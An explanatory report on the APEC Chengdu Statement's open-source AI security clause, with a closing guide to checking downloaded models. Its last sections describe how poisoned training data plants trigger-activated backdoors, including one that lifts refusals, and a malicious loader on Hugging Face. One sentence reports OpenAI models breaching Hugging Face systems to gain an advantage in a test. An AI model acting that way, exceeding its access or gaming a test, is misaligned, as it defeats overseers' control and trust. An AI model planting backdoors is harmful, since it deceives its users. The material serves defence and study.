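# The July 2026 APEC agreement on open-source AI security

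## Background: APEC and freely downloadable AI models

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a forum of 21 members, including the United States and China. On 23 July 2026, its members' ministers for telecommunications and digital policy met in Chengdu, in south-western China, and adopted the Chengdu Statement, a joint text on digital technology and AI. In paragraph 15, the open-source clause, they encouraged support for open-source AI models with strong security assurance, meaning evidence that a system has the security properties its makers claim.

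### APEC and its rules

APEC began in 1989 as an informal dialogue group on trade and investment. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists 21 members: Australia, Brunei Darussalam, Canada, Chile, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea, Peru, the Philippines, Russia, Singapore, Chinese Taipei (Taiwan's name in the forum), Thailand, the United States and Viet Nam. APEC calls them economies, not countries, because they deal with one another there as economic entities. The term also allows Hong Kong and Chinese Taipei to take part alongside China. Hosts keep flags, emblems and anthems out of the meetings because these could imply a political status.

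APEC members make decisions by consensus, with equal weight for every view, and the decisions do not bind them. APEC's *How we work* describes the forum as the only intergovernmental grouping that works to reduce trade barriers without requiring legally binding obligations of its members. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, is based on treaties. APEC also has little money to reward compliance. Its members contribute a total of 5 million US dollars a year to the central budget, which pays for a secretariat in Singapore and various projects.

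Any APEC member can keep a sentence out of an agreed text, so every sentence that remains must be acceptable to the most reluctant government. But because APEC texts are not binding, a government gives up little by agreeing to them.

An APEC text usually starts in a working group of officials and technical experts. Two of these groups, the Telecommunications and Information Working Group and the Digital Economy Steering Group, handle digital matters. Four committees coordinate the groups. Senior officials, one team from each economy, rank above the committees. They meet three or four times a year and prepare recommendations for ministers and leaders. Ministers then meet by subject, such as finance, energy or telecommunications, and pass their own recommendations to the leaders, who meet once a year, normally in the last quarter. The leaders' declaration sets APEC's priorities for the following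 year. The outgoing chair of the senior officials turns the instructions of ministers and leaders into a list of tasks for the next host.

The Chengdu Statement therefore comes from APEC's ministers, who rank one level below its leaders. When the ministers adopted it, the leaders' meeting was still four months away, and the leaders could repeat the open-source clause, reword it or leave it out.

China hosted APEC in 2026. The *Guidelines for Hosting APEC Meetings*, a revised draft of which went to senior officials for approval (APEC, 2014), describes the host's powers. The host holds the chair from 1 January to 31 December, collects members' views, drafts the year's theme and agenda, nominates the chair of the senior officials and almost always chairs the ministerial meetings. This gives it a good deal of influence over what members discuss. China chose "Openness, Innovation, Cooperation"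 as its priorities, and its Minister of Industry and Information Technology, Li Lecheng, chaired the Chengdu meeting.

However, the host cannot write the result alone. It needs the consent of all members even to invite a guest to a ministerial meeting. If the members disagree on a subject, the host can publish a chair's statement in its own name, as South Korea did after the ministerial meeting of August 2025. In that statement, APEC (2025) recorded that some delegations had spoken about Ukraine and Gaza and that others had replied that APEC is not the place to resolve geopolitical questions. The joint statement from the same meeting does not mention either war. The Chengdu Statement is a joint text, and APEC (2026) described its contents as the consensus of the ministers in the notice of publication. So neither Washington nor Beijing objected to the open-source clause strongly enough to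 block it, though this does not show how much either government wanted it.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well. The finished weights hold everything the model has learned, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it.

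The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and people can use the model only by sending requests to the developer's service. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is a current example. The developer can refuse a request, close a user's account or change the model at any time.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. It put the files on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, so that others could run the model independently (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). But the model has 3 trillion weights (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). Even at one byte per weight, they take up about 3 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold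 in memory. In practice, companies, universities and governments run models of this size, and individuals run much smaller ones or pay somebody else to host a large one.

In the strict sense, open-source AI requires the developer to publish the model's weights, its code and enough information about the training data for an outsider to study the model and rebuild it. Few developers do this. In *The state of open source AI* (2026), Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative and found none that came with the required information about training data. Mozilla also described an exception, Apertus, a Swiss national model. A public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

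Governments often call any model with downloadable weights "open source." This matters for security because someone who has only the weights can test how the model behaves but cannot inspect its training data.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

Published weights are files that people can copy and run without any contact with the developer. The developer can delete the original page but not the copies. If someone later finds a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it or stop using the old one.

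Modified versions add to the problem because a fault in an original model may pass into the models made from it, each of which has its own publisher and users. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng).

Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, shows how a developer gives up control over who can use a model by publishing its weights. The company unveiled Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. At that point, Moonshot alone decided who could use the model. It also planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explained that publication would let other organisations host and modify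 Kimi K3 themselves. Moonshot would then be able to turn users away only from its own service.

The developer of an open-weight model has to do most of its security checking before release, because afterward whoever runs a copy of that version has to monitor and fix it. A company with a closed model can continue to monitor how people use it and fix problems after release.

### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

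Chinese companies make most of these models. Besides Moonshot and Alibaba, the main developers are DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which makes the GLM models. Hugging Face's autumn 2026 survey, as reported by 凤凰网, found that most of the site's most popular open models are Chinese. Price is part of their appeal. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's closed model, Claude Fable 5, in one web page design test in the survey. GLM-5.2 had a list price of 4.40 dollars per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of a word), compared with 50 dollars for Claude Fable 5. The strongest American open-weight model in early December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, whose weights had been public for only two days.

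Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores models on an index that combines many tests, and counts an open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before, and Amazon Ergo had 323, a lag of 177 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model is released, so Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out.

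Other measurements from 2026 used different tests. The research institute Epoch AI tracks general capability and cyber capability with separate indexes in its ongoing series *Open-weight models*. Cyber capability is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests in the summer. Mozilla estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

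| Measurement | Basis of comparison | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | about 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Hugging Face, reported by 凤凰网, December 2026 | Combined leaderboard | 2 to 5 months |
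| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The results for general ability agree fairly well on a lag of between two and five months, but the choice of index can change the estimate. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 in October on another index from the testing company Raschka used, ahead of three closed flagships on 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 58. By that measure there was hardly any lag. Raschka avoided that index for comparisons over time because its tests change from version to version. All these figures count only models that the public can use, and closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

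The gaps measured on cyber tasks are the most relevant to security, and they are longer. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February on narrow tasks, and about as well as one from the previous November on longer exercises in simulated networks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, so it concluded that the gap was shrinking. Epoch AI's later estimate of six to seven months does not confirm this, but the two organizations used different tests, so comparing their figures cannot establish a trend. Either way, cyber skills that appear in a closed model have tended to appear in a downloadable one within about seven months. In October, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to create working attacks from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, at a cost of roughly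 $1,000 per attack.

On the day of the Chengdu meeting, before Kimi K3's weights were public, the US standards agency NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment, by Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, included a test of whether the model could build a complete attack from a known weakness.

### What APEC had said about AI before Chengdu

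On 30 October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the most advanced models by about three months on average. Two days later, APEC's leaders adopted a five-year AI plan that does not mention open models.

The digital ministers had met a few months earlier, from 4 to 6 August 2025, in Incheon, South Korea. Their joint statement (APEC, 2025) did not mention open source. They addressed security mainly in paragraphs 6 and 10. In paragraph 6, they called for the "secure adoption" of a broad range of technologies, including AI. In paragraph 10, they named safety, security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability as the keys to making digital technology benefit everyone, and stressed the need for policies to protect businesses, individuals and workers from digital threats. They set out no expectations for AI model developers. They commended the work then under way, led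 by South Korea, on an APEC plan for AI.

The leaders adopted that plan at Gyeongju on 1 November 2025. The *APEC Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative (2026–2030)* (APEC, 2025) sets three goals: helping economies adopt AI, building skills, and attracting investment in infrastructure such as data centres and power grids. Most of its actions involve sharing information and encouraging voluntary effort. The most concrete item is an Asia-Pacific AI Center, which South Korea had decided to set up, pay for and run by itself.

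The Initiative does not mention open source either. It mentions security in four places. One of the overall objectives is to promote "secure, accessible and reliable AI ecosystems for all", two of the actions on investment concern secure infrastructure, and a passage on "Secure and Reliable Adoption" repeats the Incheon list of qualities almost word for word but leaves out safety. The word "safety" appears nowhere in the Initiative, and nothing in the text explains the omission. The leaders also did not discuss AI models as products, and used the word "models" only for models of public-private partnership.

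The leaders arranged for the two digital working groups to review progress on the Initiative at a joint meeting every year, with a final review in 2030. The results go into a report to senior officials. At Chengdu, the ministers named the Initiative among the plans that guide their work. An economy that wants to report what it has done about the open-source clause would probably do so at the yearly meeting.

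## What the Chengdu Statement says and what it commits anyone to

The open-source clause is three sentences long and comes near the end of a statement that deals mostly with internet access, skills and economic growth. The ministers did not define "strong security assurance" or commit to providing, requiring or checking it.

### The meeting of 23 July 2026

Zhang Guoqing, a Chinese vice premier, opened the meeting, according to APEC's *Ministers Seek Common Ground on AI’s Future in the Asia-Pacific* (2026). Li Lecheng then chaired discussions on three themes that China had chosen. *Results of APEC Digital AI Ministerial Meeting (TELMIN12)* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists them as digital technology and AI for development, access to digital networks, and inclusion and skills. Open source is not one of the themes, but the last of the statement's five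 parts is headed "Investment and Open Source for Digital Ecosystem". The first four parts cover access to networks, economic growth, digital skills and a trusted digital environment.

The last part has two paragraphs, one on investment and one on open source. The ministers addressed the risks of AI in the part on a trusted digital environment. They therefore treated open source mainly as a way to develop the digital economy, with security as a condition.

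Several economies sent officials below the rank of minister. Japan sent a vice minister, Imagawa Takuo, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs sent a deputy minister. Xinhua's *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (2026) reported that Thailand's digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, and a senior minister of state from Singapore, Tan Kiat How, spoke at the meeting.

The Japanese ministry named two American officials whom Imagawa met in Chengdu. Joel E. Gardner is a deputy assistant secretary for emerging technology at the State Department, and Bill Guidera is a deputy under secretary in the trade administration of the Commerce Department. Both rank well below a cabinet secretary. None of the accounts by APEC, Xinhua or the Japanese ministry names the head of the American delegation or quotes an American official. The accounts show that the United States took part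 and accepted the text, but not what its delegation thought of the open-source clause.

The United States had been more visible a year earlier, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, addressed the Incheon meeting himself. He declared American AI "open for business" and promoted a new government programme to export it (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*).

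The United States also ran one of six workshops held around the ministerial meeting in Chengdu, and Google, Meta and HP exhibited in the same hall as Tencent and Alibaba, according to China Electronics News (2026), which printed the Chinese ministry's press conference.

### Paragraph 15, phrase by phrase

The ministers began by noting the important role of "trusted open-source approaches" in digital innovation. In a diplomatic text, to "note" something is to record it, so this sentence doesn't require anyone to do anything. The ministers did not specify who has to trust an approach, or on what grounds. The word "approaches" is broad enough to include ordinary software, such as an operating system with public code. The term "AI" does not appear in the paragraph, but "models" almost certainly means AI models, since the statement is about digital technology and AI.

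The Chengdu Statement does not define "open-source" either. The strict sense would exclude almost every leading downloadable model, so the term more likely means any model with downloadable weights, though the text allows both readings.

**"While respecting security, data protection and intellectual property rights."** This condition applies to governments when they support open-source work. The ministers cited no law or treaty that would settle what counts as respect. Suppose a developer trained its model on copyrighted books, or on the outputs of a competitor's model (distillation). One government could cite the condition as a reason to avoid the model, and another could support the model by arguing that its own law permits such training. "Security" could also mean national security, in which case a government could reject a foreign model and still claim to follow the clause.

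The ministers "encourage" something eighteen times in the text that APEC published. They use firmer language in only a few places. They "call on" economies to promote innovation that addresses digital risks (paragraph 12), say they "will" continue to cooperate on data flows (paragraph 6), and reaffirm a commitment to teach people digital skills (paragraph 10). The open-source clause uses none of this firmer language and sets no deadline, budget or reporting duty.

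The ministers encouraged "support" from member economies, which could mean grants, computing time for developers, use of the models in government offices, or a decision not to restrict them. A government with any open-source programme can probably count it as support.

Assurance in the technical sense means evidence, so a government that applies the phrase "strong security assurance" needs to know which security properties matter, what evidence is good enough, and who should judge it. The ministers settled none of these questions. A government might therefore accept a developer's report on its own tests or insist on tests by an independent laboratory.

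The ministers also asked nothing of developers directly. Assurance is a criterion for choosing which models to support, so a developer that ignores it risks at most losing government support. The ministers gave no advice about models without assurance, and did not ask governments to restrict them, warn users about them or stop funding them.

In the phrase **"through development and deployment,"** development includes gathering data, training the model and testing it, and deployment means putting the model to use. The developer of a closed model usually controls both, but someone other than the developer often deploys an open-weight model.

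Xinhua's report on the Chengdu meetings contains an example. AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of open-source models for Southeast Asian languages, and built its flagship model on Alibaba's Qwen. The ASEAN Foundation in Jakarta uses SEA-LION for a chatbot on its learning platform. If the chatbot ran on the flagship, Alibaba could provide evidence about the original training, but not about the changes made in Singapore or how the foundation runs the service. Evidence would have to come from all three organisations, and the ministers did not say who would collect it.

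The clause also does not mention the publication of the weights, an irreversible step between development and deployment. A rule about security assurance would probably require certain checks to be complete by then, but the clause does not.

Finally, the ministers encouraged governments to cooperate with open-source communities. They did not name any, and the term could include volunteer programmers, non-profit foundations and companies that publish models. They attached no security condition and did not specify the form or purpose of the cooperation.

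### The forum statement and the Chinese wording

The next day, China hosted the APEC High-Level Forum on AI, also in Chengdu. Zhuang Rongwen, who heads China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, opened the forum. The participants included ministers, officials, business people and academics, according to APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026).

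APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), which came out of the forum, repeats the central sentence of the open-source clause word for word, from "While respecting security" to "development and deployment", but leaves out the sentences on trusted approaches and open-source communities. The whole document is about AI, so "models" there clearly means AI models.

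The forum statement's sentence on open source is in the part on innovation, after praise for "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches", and not in the separate part on the secure development and deployment of AI. Like the ministers' statement, it places open source with economic policy.

At the forum, the economies made one firmer promise, to organise policy dialogues on AI at the plenary meetings of the Digital Economy Steering Group, one of APEC's two digital working groups. They listed the subjects as innovation, adoption, access and "other emerging issues". Officials could discuss security assurance for open models under the last of these, but they are not required to.

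The Cyberspace Administration of China's *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明* (2026) gives the forum statement in Chinese and English on one page. The English sentence is the same in both APEC statements, so the page also shows how a Chinese agency understands the words the ministers adopted. Readers can also compare the Japanese government's translation of the ministers' statement and *APEC economies issue AI-cooperation statement at China forum* (2026), a summary of the forum statement by the trade news service MLex.

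| Version | Wording | Approximate meaning |
|---|---|---|
| English original | strong security assurance | strong evidence, or a strong promise, of security |
| Chinese | 强大安全保障措施 | strong measures to protect safety or security |
| Japanese | 強固なセキュリティ保証 | a firm guarantee of security |
| MLex summary | strong security safeguards | strong protective measures |

The Chinese version ends in *cuoshi*, "measures", so it refers to the protection itself. The English word "assurance" can refer to proof that the protection works. If a developer removes instructions for making weapons from its training data and trains the model to refuse questions about them, it has taken protective measures, as in the Chinese text. To provide assurance in the technical sense, it would also have to show that people who try hard to get the information from the model fail.

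However, "assurance" in everyday English can mean little more than a promise, and the sentence may not use it in the technical sense. MLex evidently did not think the difference important, since it used "safeguards" in its English summary of the English text.

A second difference comes from the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists generally use "security" for protection against deliberate attacks, such as theft or tampering, and "safety" for the prevention of harm more broadly, including accidents. Paragraph 12 of the Chengdu Statement sets the goal of a "safe, secure, reliable, trusted and resilient" digital environment. At his press conference, Li described that goal with four adjectives instead of five, using *anquan* for both "safe" and "secure". The Japanese translators avoided the ambiguity in the open-source clause by using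 *sekyuriti*, a loanword from English.

A model that gives dangerous medical advice without any attacker involved has a safety problem that would fall outside a narrow reading of the English clause, but *anquan* covers it. The Chinese wording therefore covers more kinds of harm than the English but requires less proof of protection. Officials from the two countries could each apply their own version in good faith and reach different conclusions about the same model. Because the text is not binding, no court or APEC body has to decide between them.

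### The clause in the rest of the statement

Other paragraphs leave governments even more freedom. In paragraph 3, the ministers acknowledge "member economies’ different approaches to their respective digital and AI policies". A government that licenses AI models and one that does not regulate them can both cite this sentence in support of their policies. The statement does not require either to change its rules or to recognise the other's tests.

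In paragraph 11, the ministers encourage economies to promote "voluntary sharing" of AI knowledge and technologies "on mutually acceptable terms". Governments can therefore keep their export controls, and companies can keep their model weights private. Sharing security evidence is also voluntary, so an economy that discovers a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) in a popular model has no duty under the statement to tell the others.

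In paragraph 13, the Chengdu Statement encourages economies to exchange good practice with companies, researchers and civil society on subjects including the security of information systems, supply chain resilience and technical standards. All three could apply to a downloaded model, and officials could use the exchanges to work out what evidence a model's developer should supply. But this paragraph, too, describes the exchange as voluntary, and it does not mention models.

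The ministers name three risks in paragraph 12: data breaches, online scams, and the deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies. They write most strongly about scams, over which they express "deep concern". The words "risks such as" show that they did not intend a complete list. Even so, they left out most of the dangers that specialists discuss in connection with open-weight models. The statement does not name:

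- backdoors or other tampering with a model before someone downloads it
- the removal of a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, which is further training
- AI-assisted cyberattacks
- help with biological or chemical weapons
- fabricated images, audio and political disinformation
- errors and bias in a model that nobody has attacked or misused
- models that act against the instructions of their developers or users

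"Deliberate misuse" is broad enough to cover cyberattacks, weapons and disinformation, but not errors, bias or loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

Some participants spoke about risk more broadly than the ministers did in their statement. At the press conference, Li referred to dangers from AI itself as well as from its use. Imagawa told the meeting that rules were critically important for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". He recommended the Hiroshima AI Process to economies outside the G7 group of rich democracies. The process is an international effort to make AI developers more transparent and accountable. The final statement does not mention it or propose any common rules.

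### Did the United States and China sign an agreement?

*US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026), an article in the Pakistani newspaper *The News International*, reports that the 21 economies "signed" a joint statement and that Li called it the first of its kind. This version of events made the clause newsworthy.

The United States and China both accepted the statement, as did Peru and Papua New Guinea. It contains no promise from either country to the other. It mentions China only as the host and chair, and doesn't mention the United States. The two governments held direct talks that week in Washington, where China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, met American officials on 22 and 23 July to prepare for a meeting of the two presidents, according to ICAS's *Trade 'n Tech Dispatch* (2026).

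The shared text also does not show that the United States and China trust each other's models, since both can support "trusted" open-source AI while disagreeing completely about which models deserve trust. In February, around an earlier APEC meeting, a State Department spokesperson told Reuters that Chinese AI promotes Communist Party "propaganda and censorship", The Express Tribune (2026) reported. China has rejected such accusations.

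The ministers adopted the Chengdu Statement but did not sign it. APEC announced that they had "issued" the statement, both the Japanese ministry and Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026) wrote that the meeting had "adopted" it, and the published text has no signatures. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reported that 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai the previous week to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. That organisation has a headquarters, whereas the Chengdu meeting created no comparable body.

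Other descriptions also make the statement sound weightier than it is. Xinhua called it an "action framework", although it assigns no actions to particular governments. *China Hosts 2026 APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, from SESEC, a European standards office in China, called it a "formal intergovernmental agreement". Governments did formally agree on the statement's wording, but a reader could easily take that phrase to mean a treaty.

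Li's claim that this was a first is more careful in Chinese than in the newspaper's paraphrase. According to China Electronics News, he said that the meeting had for the first time raised open source to the level of ministerial cooperation in APEC. The 2025 texts are consistent with this, since they do not mention open source. But Chengdu was only the second meeting of APEC ministers under the "Digital and AI" title, after the one in Incheon, which APEC (2025) called the "first-ever". It was also the twelfth meeting in an older series for telecommunications ministers, according to a notice from before the event (APEC, 2026), and Li did not compare the statement with the earlier ones in that series.

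The Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI Is Powering a More Inclusive Digital Economy* reports that a researcher presented findings on open-source AI at Incheon, so the subject was not new to the ministers either. In Chengdu, they put it into an agreed text for the first time.

Li's own summary of the clause left out security assurance, the condition that foreign headlines emphasised. He told reporters that the ministers had recognised the importance of intellectual property while encouraging economies to support open-source practices and join international open-source AI communities. He discussed security elsewhere in the press conference, so the omission does not prove that he considered it unimportant, but it suggests that the Chinese ministry saw the support for open source as the achievement.

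### What analysts made of it

The News International also paraphrased two analysts. One, Wei Sun, the principal analyst for AI at the research firm Counterpoint, thought it significant that Washington and Beijing had both embraced trusted open-source AI. In her view, the wording on security assurance gives hesitant governments a way to test, verify and use open models. She thought the debate had moved from whether models should be open or closed to which "ecosystem", or family of models and related products, regulators and businesses will trust.

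Her point about hesitant governments is plausible. An official who wants to use a downloadable model can now cite a text that both the United States and China accepted, and can present testing as part of the policy. But the statement doesn't specify a test. The competition over trust that Sun describes could also divide the region, because American and Chinese officials can disagree about whether Chinese models meet the condition.

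Winston Ma, an adjunct professor of law at New York University, saw a convergence on open-source ecosystems and computing infrastructure, and took it as a sign that the region is moving towards open-weight systems linked to state-sponsored energy, telecommunications and digital infrastructure. The ministers did write about energy and digital networks in paragraph 14 of the statement, but they appealed there to investors and venture capital firms and did not mention state sponsorship. They never mentioned computing infrastructure by name. Li did when he described the results of the meeting to reporters, so Ma's interpretation fits the host's account better than the agreed text.

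A sceptic can argue that the clause changes nothing. It requires no new law, spending or test, and every government can interpret its main terms to suit existing policy. A government that already promotes open models can continue to do so, and one that distrusts them can cite the security condition. Observers will learn little from a government's compliance, because no government can fail to comply.

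Zweifel-Keegan, who works for a professional association of privacy specialists, wrote about China's promotion of open models in Shanghai, a few days before the Chengdu meeting. He argued that countries which adopt and adapt Chinese models also spread Chinese technical standards and give the developers free testing and improvement. If he is right, which models governments and companies choose will matter much more than a sentence about supporting open models.

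Technical standards are also the most likely way for the clause to have some effect. SESEC reported that China plans to work with APEC economies on mutual recognition of standards and on open-source projects. If several economies accepted the same tests for downloadable models, a developer could produce one set of evidence for all of them, and "strong security assurance" would gain a practical meaning. APEC is suited to this work. CCPIT's *China-APEC seek even tighter technology ties* (2026) reports that APEC's executive director, Eduardo Pedrosa, described its strength as sharing good practice and helping systems work together, rather than imposing a single approach. But the ministers did not ask any APEC group to draw up such tests, so an economy that wants them would have to propose the work itself.

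## How an adopter can check that a downloaded model is secure

The Chengdu Statement contains no test for models, so a ministry or company that wants to run someone else's model has to decide for itself what to check. It can be almost certain that it received the files the developer published. But it can learn much less about how the model will behave, because nobody can work that out from the weights, and a test covers only the situations the tester thought of.

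### Files that run code

An open-weight model is downloaded as a folder containing the weights, configuration files and sometimes small programs that load the model. Some file formats can store instructions along with the weights. The best known is pickle, a standard way of saving data in the programming language Python. A program that opens a pickle file follows the instructions inside to rebuild the saved data, and an attacker can add an instruction that installs malware. According to the security blog Hive Security, the usual command for downloading a model does not run the publisher's programs by default. However, a pickle file can still carry harmful code, and a setting called trust_remote_code allows the publisher's programs to run on the user's machine. Some legitimate models need this setting because the standard software does not yet support their design.

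In spring 2026, an attacker used a loading program of this kind in a fake "OpenAI Privacy Filter" on Hugging Face, supposedly a tool for removing private information from training data. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports that it reached the top of the site's trending list and that its loader installed software that steals passwords. CipherWatch put the number of victims at 244,000, though this may be a count of downloads, which automated programs can inflate. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* reports that the security firm HiddenLayer found the harmful code in files next to the weights. A scan of the weights alone would have missed it. Blockport also reports that HiddenLayer found six other repositories with almost identical loaders.

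An adopter can avoid most of this danger on its own. It can insist on safetensors, a format that stores only numbers and a description of their layout. It can also leave trust_remote_code off and open each new model on an isolated machine with no internet connection. If a model needs the publisher's code to run, a programmer has to read that code first.

### Hashes and signatures

If a developer publishes the cryptographic hash of its model, an adopter can check that its own copy is identical by computing the copy's hash and comparing the two. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string.

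This check is only as reliable as the source of the published hash. An attacker who controls the developer's download page can replace both the model and the hash, and the two will match. The model-download site Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, a week before the Chengdu meeting, and OpenAI later announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Those models were looking for information that would help them in a test, but an intruder with other aims might target the model files.

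A digital signature addresses this problem. The developer holds a private key, a secret number, and uses it to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can produce a valid one without the private key, so an attacker who controls the download page cannot sign a replacement model in the developer's name. The adopter has to get the public key from somewhere other than that page, or the attacker could replace the key too. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models in 2025, but signing has not become routine.

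A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. Checking for one would have exposed the fake OpenAI release. But a signature proves nothing about the quality of the model, and a developer can sign a model that contains a backdoor, knowingly or not.

The signature on a model also does not cover converted copies. To save memory, many users run a compressed version, in which each weight takes up fewer bytes. The compressed files have different hashes, so the original's signature does not apply to them. If the developer has not signed a compressed version, an adopter can make its own from the signed original or trust whoever made the compressed copy.

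### Records of a model's origin

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. Software companies use these lists to check whether a program contains a component with a known flaw. For a model, the list would name the parent model, the training data, any other model whose outputs the model was trained on, and the exact version of each. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software, have fields for this information.

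Suppose researchers find a backdoor in one version of Alibaba's Qwen. An agency with good records could look up which of its systems are built on that version. Without records, it might not know that it uses Qwen at all, because the model could be inside a product it bought. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the US economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

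A bill of materials is still only a statement by the person who wrote it, but an outsider can test some entries. Fine-tuning usually changes weights by small amounts, so comparing two sets of weights can often confirm that one model descends from the other. Claims about training data are much harder to test because in most cases only the developer has the data, although an outsider can search the data of a fully open model such as the Swiss Apertus. Many developers make no such claims. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, lists the collection and labelling of the training data as "undisclosed".

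### Backdoors from poisoned training data

A developer can unknowingly release a model with a backdoor. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can write documents in which a particular phrase, the trigger, always comes before some unwanted behaviour. If enough of these documents end up in the training data, the model learns the connection. It then behaves normally until somebody includes the trigger in a prompt.

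Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models train on so much text that even a small share would be an impractical number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data to make the models write gibberish whenever they saw a trigger. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then a few hundred random word fragments. They trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and runs with different amounts of clean data.

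The attack's success was measured by perplexity, a number for how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

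An attacker could therefore succeed with a few hundred web pages if the developer's filters missed them. Gibberish is easy to notice and does little damage, but Souly and colleagues also tested other behaviours. In one experiment, they trained an existing model of 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after the trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

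The largest model in the study is far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion weights, so the figure of 250 may not hold for the models that most interest governments. It also may not hold for subtler behaviour, such as writing code with a security hole for one particular customer. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, though how much depended on how they had inserted it. An adopter that fine-tunes a model may weaken a backdoor in the same way, but it cannot rely on this.

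Ordinary tests rarely find backdoors, because the tester would have to use the trigger by chance. Specialised scanners search for unusual patterns in the weights or for short phrases that change the output sharply. To judge a scanner, an adopter needs its detection rate (the share of backdoored models it catches) and its false-alarm rate (the share of clean models it flags).

When few models have backdoors, even a low false-alarm rate can make most of a scanner's alarms false. For example, if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scanner with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag 9 of the 10 backdoored models among 10,000, along with about 500 clean ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real, so an alarm would be a reason to examine a model more closely, but not to reject it. A clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to roughly one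 in 9,500.

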